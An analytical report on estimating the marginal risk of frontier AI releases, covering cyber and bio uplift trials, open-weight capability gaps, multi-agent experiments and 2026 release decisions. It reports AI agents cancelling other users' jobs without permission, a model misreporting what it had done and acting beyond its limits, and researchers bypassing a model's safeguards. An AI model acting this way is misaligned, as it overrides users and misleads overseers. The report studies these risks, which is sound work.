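The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial of 157 people to see how much AI helps less skilled cyberattackers. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with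 AI.

Unlike the earlier trial, that follow-up study by Sperisen and colleagues found that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. These agents carry out tasks themselves instead of advising a person. The earlier trial had become a poor guide to the risk within three months of ending. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that long, rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes running new trials about every six months.

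### The gpt-oss study

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran tests on models rather than on human participants. Attackers can alter open weights, so testing only the version it planned to release would have missed part of the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tested versions meant to be as dangerous as a skilled and well-funded attacker could make them, and compared these with two baselines (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

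One comparison model was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in biology and cybersecurity. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but did worse on the others. It also did worse in cybersecurity, where every model scored zero in simulated networks unless it got hints.

The other baseline was the open models already available from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss was generally slightly more capable in biology than any of these. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. They said this finding contributed to the decision to release.

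The comparison with o3 measured how dangerous gpt-oss was in total, and the comparison with open models measured its marginal risk. In the second comparison, Wallace and colleagues altered only their own model, although attackers could alter the others too. The study therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk, which is a safer mistake than understating it before an irreversible release.

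Other mistakes could have made the release look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full abilities, and that test scores don't capture things like how easy a model is to run. Models that look safe when tested alone can also be riskier together. Like Alaga and Chen, Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

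The laboratory trial later provided some indirect reassurance. Participants who had o3 were not clearly more successful than the control group, even though o3 did better than the altered gpt-oss on most tests. But that result applies only to novices. If the trial had found that o3 clearly helped, OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

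### Agents that get in each other's way

Uplift trials study one user at a time, but people increasingly send AI agents into places where other people's agents are also at work. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own. They used 77 scenarios in four settings, and in each one the users competed for something scarce. For Claude Opus 5, with team members able to message one another, three of the settings gave these results:

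| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

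The agents failed in different ways. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Letting agents message each other did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without a messaging channel (81%) than with one (70%) in the runs that allow a comparison.

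Much of the loss was avoidable. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what they heard, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, well above the shared agent's. But when agents belong to strangers, it is unlikely that anyone can give them all the same instructions.

The baseline in this experiment is a shared agent that sees everyone's request, an option that strangers who use different companies' products rarely have. The experiment shows what people lose by using separate agents instead of a shared one, but not that they would be better off with no agents.

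*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share a goal. Either one agent or a team of nine had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

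With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software scored about 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. The effect of working in a team therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a developer can't predict it by testing one agent alone. The developer also doesn't decide how customers will arrange their agents after a release.

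Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole or to fix a problem they found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where those behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

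The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the team's score by 26 points, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32. The combined gain is about 10 points less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two measures seem to overlap, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

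### The sample size an interaction needs

To find out whether the harms of two models overlap, add or compound, researchers would need four groups of people: one with neither model, one with only model A, one with only model B, and one with both. The biology trials did not use this design. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group had models from three companies at once, so the result can't show what would change if one company withdrew its models.

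Such a trial also has to be large. Suppose each group has n people and individual results have variance σ². The average effect of A is the difference between the 2n people who have A and the 2n who don't. The interaction is the effect of A among people who have B, minus its effect among people who don't, so it combines four averages of n people each. The variances are

average effect: σ²/2n + σ²/2n = σ²/n

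interaction: σ²/n + σ²/n + σ²/n + σ²/n = 4σ²/n.

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. It is the square root of the variance, which is four times as large for the interaction as for the average effect, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Halving a standard error requires four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect equally reliably requires four times the sample.

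If about half the participants succeed at a task, a trial needs about 196 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 20 percentage points. Detecting an interaction of 20 points takes 784 people, and detecting one of 10 points takes 3,136, about six times as many as took part in Amazon's study.

Some interactions are much easier to detect than others. The sample has to grow by a factor of

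4 × (average effect ÷ interaction)².

In the earlier example of models A and B, when the harms overlap completely, A adds 40 if B has not been released and nothing if it has. The average effect is 20 and the interaction is −40, so the factor is 1, and a trial large enough to detect the average effect could also detect the overlap. When the harms compound, A adds 40 without B and 50 with it. The average effect is 45 and the interaction is only 10, so the factor is 81.

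Trials of a practical size are therefore much more likely to reveal that two models are substitutes than that they slightly compound each other's effects. A developer arguing that its model adds nothing new may be able to find experimental support, while someone worried about mild compounding probably can't, even if they are right. Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that the effects add. Hong and colleagues, for instance, tested whether AI's help with cell culture depended on participants' reasoning ability or their experience with biology or AI. They found no sign that it did, but with 153 people they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

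Experiments on AI agents can avoid this problem more easily because researchers can rerun them. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. A score between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation much above 50, so the standard error of an interaction between two models and two arrangements is at most about 18 points. The 58-point difference between the team effects for Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 is more than three times that. But such experiments can require a lot of computation. Running all 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark once, with a team of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

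### Effects outside the experiment

An uplift trial randomizes which people get access to a model, but not which companies release one. It can't show whether publishing a model would lead a rival to publish one sooner, because rivals don't respond to laboratory experiments.

Tests of attackers' skills usually keep the target the same throughout, whereas in reality its owners may patch it, perhaps with the help of the same model. Researchers could include defenders, but then one participant's result would depend on what others had access to. The usual solution, which the guidelines for AI trials recommend, is to randomise whole groups instead of individuals. This requires many more participants and still captures only the defences that people can put up during the experiment.

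Multiplying the uplift measured in a trial by the number of potential attackers can also give the wrong figure for total harm, because a trial doesn't measure the extra harm done when break-ins outnumber responders.

Real attackers may have more time, stronger motives and better equipment than volunteers, but they also have to obtain materials and avoid getting caught. According to GovAI's review of the laboratory trial, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. This is one reason to compare their results with data from deployed models.

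Rare harms are the hardest to study in this way. If none of 77 people given a model managed to do something dangerous, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 38 of every 1,000 people who tried it after a release would succeed.

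## Field data and expert estimates of what a release changes

After a release, analysts can observe some of what trials miss, such as how soon rivals catch up and how quickly defenders repair flaws. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so estimating its effect requires either a well-designed comparison or expert judgement.

### How far behind open models are

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get a comparable one elsewhere. To estimate how long that takes, analysts take the best open model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached it.

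Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares open and closed models using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the result as of October 2026, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind it. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

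For general ability, the gap can be much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after a publicly available closed model first reached its score. For Ergo, an Amazon model that leads the American open models, the gap at release was 175 days.

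The gap also depends on when one measures it, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Epoch AI's figure counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for at least a month, so GLM-5.3's gap at release was probably five or six months. A developer that wants to know how long a restriction will last needs the gap at release.

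In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

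Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Measurement | What the models had to do | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
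| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Mozilla | Long tasks of many kinds | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open models look worse on private tests than on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on questions similar to the public ones, which raises scores more than ability. If so, the shorter gaps in the table understate how far open models trail closed ones.

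These gaps also leave out any closed model that open models have not yet matched. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's index in April and was still ahead of GLM-5.3 in October, but Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks. The wait for a substitute for Mythos Preview was therefore about five months if the substitute only has to build complete attacks similarly well, or more than six if it has to match the index score.

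### From a test score to a working attack

In Commey's model, attackers have a substitute once they can use a model that is good enough for a particular job. This can happen before an open model matches the closed one's score, because many jobs don't need the best model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Although GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the best closed models on the cybersecurity index, it worked backwards from the fixes and built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

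Attackers may also have more than one route to a substitute. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding per month and the routes are independent, their success rates add. Suppose a good enough open model would take six months to appear on average, and getting access through theft or an intermediary would take 12. Those are rates of two and one a year, or three together, so an attacker who can use either route waits four months on average.

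A working substitute can also arrive later than one would expect from the score. The file for Kimi K3, a large open model from July, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised processors. The best open model that fits on one processor scored 23 points below the top on the index Mozilla used. A criminal group can rent hardware, but it still has to set up the model, connect it to hacking tools and get past active defenders, which AISI's simulated networks did not have.

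The choice of measurement makes a large difference to policy. Take the 168-day defender-first window again, with Commey's assumed speed for defenders:

| Average wait for a substitute | Chance that defenders finish first, within the window |
|---|---|
| 64 days | 30% |
| 6.5 months | 50% |
| 10 months | 55% |

The formula assumes that a substitute is equally likely to arrive at any time. If one always arrived after exactly 6.5 months, none could arrive during the window, and the chance would be 68% instead of 50%. A developer therefore needs to know both the average wait and how much it varies.

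### Whether defenders keep up

From January to mid-November 2026, vulnerability databases recorded more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

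Even with that stable share, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. If 1.4% are exploited, that is 700 out of 50,000 flaws but 1,400 out of 100,000. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

The number of recorded software flaws depends on how hard people look for them as well as on how insecure software is. When defenders find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, the count rises even though users are safer. The count would also rise if AI were finding many minor flaws that no attacker wants to use.

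The record on repairs is weaker. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI, which VulnCheck reviewed critically in November. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Glasswing is the programme that gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. About 4% of these 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

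This suggests that AI now finds flaws faster than maintainers repair them, but a count on one date can't show how long repairs take. If the backlog is steady at 4,866, each flaw waits about five months when maintainers receive and fix 1,000 a month, but only about one month when they receive and fix 5,000. To tell these cases apart, we need the dates when each flaw was reported and repaired. We also need to know how severe each flaw is, because maintainers may sensibly fix the worst ones first.

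As Lee's test showed, faster repairs also help most when updates reach users quickly, and a ledger of fixes doesn't measure that.

None of these figures measures the effect of a particular release. They combine the work of many models and human researchers, and they don't show how many flaws people would have found, exploited or repaired without any one model.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

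Suppose an analyst compares the number of cyberattacks before and after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026. Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public three weeks earlier, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. A change in the number of attacks could come from any of these models, from two of them used together, or from a trend that began before any of them was released.

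The usual remedy is a comparison group that the release doesn't reach. This doesn't work if the release indirectly affects that group too, a problem statisticians call interference. Suppose two groups of companies, A and B, would each suffer 100 attacks a month without the release, and only group A gets a model that helps it find and fix flaws. The table shows two invented results.

| | Attacks on A | Attacks on B | Difference between A and B | True change in total attacks |
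|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some attackers switch from A to B | 80 | 110 | −30 | −10 |
| A's repairs also protect B | 80 | 85 | −5 | −35 |

In the first case, the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because half of the attacks that A avoids fall on B. In the second, both groups use some of the same software, so the comparison misses most of the benefit.

Releases also interfere with one another, because developers learn from their rivals' models. They can train on a rival's outputs (distillation) or copy methods the rival has shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and copying. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the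 gap might hardly change.

If this is right, analysts can't use the date of a Chinese release to show what would have happened without the American ones. Gaps measured while companies release most of their models may also understate how long a restriction would delay rivals. However, the figure of 13 to 14 months assumes conditions nobody has observed, and rivals can also learn from published research, leaks and theft. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview within about five months, even though Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview from the start.

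Staggered access would provide better evidence about defenders. Suppose 60 approved organisations are waiting for a model and the developer can admit 15 a month. If it draws lots for the order, researchers can compare the organisations that have access with those still waiting. Other releases and trends during the month should affect both groups about equally. This takes little extra work if the developer would have admitted organisations in stages anyway.

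To reduce interference, the developer could randomly assign access to whole clusters of organisations that share software, such as all the hospitals using one records system. It could also give access to a quarter of the organisations in some clusters and three quarters in others. If organisations still waiting for access do better in the clusters where more have it, other organisations' repairs are protecting them, but if they do worse, attackers may be turning to them. The most useful outcome to measure would be the time from finding a flaw to installing its patch.

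Researchers can't measure the effect of releasing open weights by staggering access, because everyone can download the weights on the same day. For hosted access, a developer could tighten its safeguards in randomly chosen weeks and see whether misuse falls. But attackers might wait for a week with looser safeguards, which would make the tighter safeguards look more effective than they are.

### Building a risk estimate from its parts

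When no good comparison exists, analysts can divide a risk into parts and ask experts about each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose doing this in six steps:

1. choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a method;
2. break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate;
3. estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI;
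4. choose indicators of how much AI could help, such as benchmark scores;
5. ask experts how a given score would change each quantity;
6. combine the estimates in a simulation.

For each scenario, the calculation is

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success,

where the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack.

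Suppose 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, a successful attack costs $1 million, and each attempt has three stages that succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the first stage to 75%, the harm is $15 million, and if it raises the last stage to 20%, the harm is $20 million. If it does both, the harm is $30 million. The separate increases add up to $15 million but the joint increase is $20 million, so testing one skill at a time would understate the risk.

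Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. They first estimate alone, then discuss and revise their answers. The simulation draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range for total harm. Its result depends on whether the uncertainties are linked. Suppose each of three stages has either a 10% or a 30% chance of success, and nobody knows which. If the stages are unrelated, the average chance of completing all three is 0.8%. If they are either all easy or all hard, it is 1.4%.

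The method tests whether its reviewers notice falsified estimates. A reviewer who approves them is probably approving everything, so the test can expose careless reviewers. It is worse at confirming the real estimates, because a reviewer who catches the false ones may still share the other experts' mistakes. Murray and colleagues also compare language models with human experts and then explore using the models as estimators, where the same limit applies.

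The method's baseline is attackers who use little or no AI. To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an analyst would therefore have to run the risk model twice, with and without the release, and include the AI models already available both times. Adding up the scenarios would also miss any harm from several attacks straining the same responders.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check their method against. They argue that numbers are still more useful than words such as "significantly", because events can prove a number wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modellers know they should review it. This works for large errors, but a smaller error could remain hidden if defences improved at the same time.

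### Forecasts for two safeguards together

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records about combined safeguards. They estimated the yearly chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

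The median expert put that chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate fell back to 0.4% with both mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protection of the AI models themselves, including limits on open weights and defences against attempts to get around refusals.

Together, the safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds. This joint figure doesn't show whether either safeguard would be enough without the other. If, hypothetically, each independently stopped 70% of the added risk, either one alone would leave a total risk of 0.66%, and both would leave 0.41%, close to the experts' figure.

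If someone published open weights that made the protections on AI models useless, the risk would rise from 0.41% to 0.66% (0.25 points) with DNA screening in place, and from 0.66% to 1.5% (0.84 points) without it. The same release would add more than three times as much risk in a country that didn't screen orders.

These forecasts warrant caution. Most of the experts expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also suggests that such a test score may be a poor guide to what novices can do in practice. It will take a long time to check the forecasts against events, because even if the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic.

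### How much time a training delay gains

Experts also disagree about how much time a developer gains by slowing its own work. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate accompanies *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

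The project models AI progress as a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Progress also depends on human researchers and computing power, which remain available when one training run starts late. A simplified calculation shows how a six-week delay to a run can set progress back by only a few days. Suppose the next model would make research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about 2.5 days. If the model would instead double the speed of research, the same delay would set progress back by 21 days.

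Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate the effect of a different policy, under which companies wait before using each new AI model for their own research. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. But the wait applies to every new model, which is presumably why the total delay is longer than a single wait. A short, repeated wait may therefore delay AI progress more than a longer, one-time delay, although the estimates for the two policies concern different milestones.

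The estimate of 2 to 3 days could be too low if the next model would be a larger advance than the forecasters assume. It could also be too low if rivals depend on Anthropic's models to make progress, as ChinaTalk's argument implies, because a delay at Anthropic would then slow them too. It could be too high if rivals respond to a delay by speeding up, or if one of them would reach the dangerous capabilities first anyway. The estimate is also a median, so it doesn't show how good or bad the less likely outcomes could be. A small chance of gaining several months could be worth more than a near-certain gain of three days.

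The baseline is uncertain too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement, and a low estimate for one company's delay supports that view. His position is a reason to examine the assumptions behind the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong.

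Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment, and even a correct estimate of the time gained would not measure the benefit of that work. If the work made the next model's weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days.

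## Release decisions and what followed

Developers rarely publish the calculations behind a release, but they announce their decisions and usually give reasons. The cases below, one from 2019 and the rest from 2026, can be compared by which options the developer had, which outcomes its choice could change, what depended on other people, what the developer could undo, and what anyone learned.

### GPT-2: a delay that needed other people's help

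In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released the model in stages instead of publishing it all at once, as researchers normally did, or keeping it private indefinitely. It began with the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters, and followed with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

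With this schedule, OpenAI controlled when it released the full model, but not when others released similar ones. OpenAI had described its methods, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI published its own full model less than three months later.

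Others held back, including Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who had planned to publish a replication but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The researcher Toby Shevlane has argued that staged release depended on this kind of coordination. A delay ends as soon as one group publishes. If six groups could each publish the model, and each independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all six wait is only 53%.

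OpenAI could stop between steps, but it couldn't take back a version it had published. It used the pauses to gather evidence. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. When OpenAI published the largest version, it cited the small final increase in credibility and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

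Both findings are weaker than they look. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version that was already public, but 0.84 points higher than the one that was public in May, so OpenAI's earlier releases made the last one look small. The lack of misuse is reassuring only if the smaller versions were good enough that someone would have wanted to misuse them.

### Mythos Preview: early access for defenders

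When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because both companies publicized their safety worries while withholding their models. But Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. Mythos Preview had found real flaws in software that millions of people use, while OpenAI had only predicted that people would misuse GPT-2.

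Anthropic could have released the model to everyone, kept it private or given it to selected users. Keeping it private would have left defenders without its help while rivals caught up. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks that year and gave the model to a group of technology and security companies to strengthen their defences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among these companies.

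The benefit of early access depended on whether anyone could repair the flaws the model found. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser. Anthropic's entire public ledger listed only 217 fixes in November, so it must be incomplete. Mozilla's experience suggests that early access does the most good when the people searching for flaws can also change the code. A volunteer maintaining a program in their spare time may take months to fix that many.

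Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic extended access in June to more organisations, including power, water, telecom and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the largest targets first but leaves small hospitals waiting, which was Commey's concern about restricted access.

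Anthropic then released the same underlying model in two forms. As National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and went to a limited group. Access changed quickly over these months:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|
| February to early April | Anthropic only |
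| 7 April | First Glasswing partners (Mythos Preview) |
| Early June | More partners (Mythos Preview) |
| Week of 8 June | The public (Fable 5) and a limited group (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |

The public therefore first got a model of this class about nine weeks after the first partners did. That is much shorter than the 24-week window in Landolt and colleagues' game, but in the game, attackers get the full model when the window closes. Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to prevent that, so the end of the window was less dangerous than it would have been with open weights.

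The delay also lost Anthropic time that it could not get back, although it could restore access whenever it liked. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

The model also changed the wider debate. In June, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had mostly pushed for policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, because the evidence of danger was limited. He thought Mythos Preview and other recent developments had made the risks undeniable. Some sceptics saw the restriction as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The restriction may have been good for business, but Mozilla's fixes are evidence of a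 real benefit, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

### The June suspension

The US government's June order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only a few days after Fable 5 became public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. National Law Review describes it as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. With the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

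The investigation supported this objection. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could spot the same flaws, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Relative to those models, Fable 5 added almost no risk from these flaws.

That doesn't settle whether the order was a mistake. Easy flaws can show that a safeguard fails, but not what an attacker could do with the same bypass on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, in thousands of hours of testing. An unsure government could reasonably stop access for a few days to check, because hosted access is easy to restore. Cutting off hundreds of millions of people for 19 days is harder to justify, especially as Anthropic said it had received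 no detailed written evidence.

The suspension also led Anthropic to add a filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The real error rate may be lower, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer.

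The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). If the two companies' models could cause many of the same harms, restricting only one would have achieved little.

### GLM-5.3: publishing the weights

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages and had published the weights as the final stage by September 2026, although it could have stopped at the hosted stage. One reason to release the weights, according to the framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, is that defenders can then run the model on their own machines.

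The June suspension shows why some users might value open weights. Every company that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it on the same evening, but no government order can switch off a file that a company has already downloaded. The permanence of open weights is therefore part of their benefit as well as their risk, and an analyst who counts it only as a risk will underrate the release. GLM-5.3 may also have helped security teams outside the United States that Anthropic had not approved to use Mythos 5.

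Whether defenders gained more than attackers depended on how quickly users installed updates. Lee's test showed that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into exploits, so Z.AI's release could affect the value of Anthropic's earlier one. Each flaw that Mythos Preview helps Mozilla fix makes updated browsers safer, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 can use the fix as a clue for attacking browsers that don't have the update. The two releases together could therefore leave people who update slowly worse off than either would alone.

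Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages gave defenders some time and gave Z.AI a chance to learn from what its partners found. But the earlier stages were useful as tests only if some finding would have led Z.AI to stop the release. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault that selected access can't fix

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing long tasks without help, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The model also started tasks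 without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

CBS News reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness" when the work gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont also reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to balance greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

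Persistence, disregard for limits and dishonesty make one another worse. In this invented example, two models each meet an obstacle in 100 tasks:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where it keeps trying | 40 | 80 |
| Share of those where it breaks a limit | 5% | 10% |
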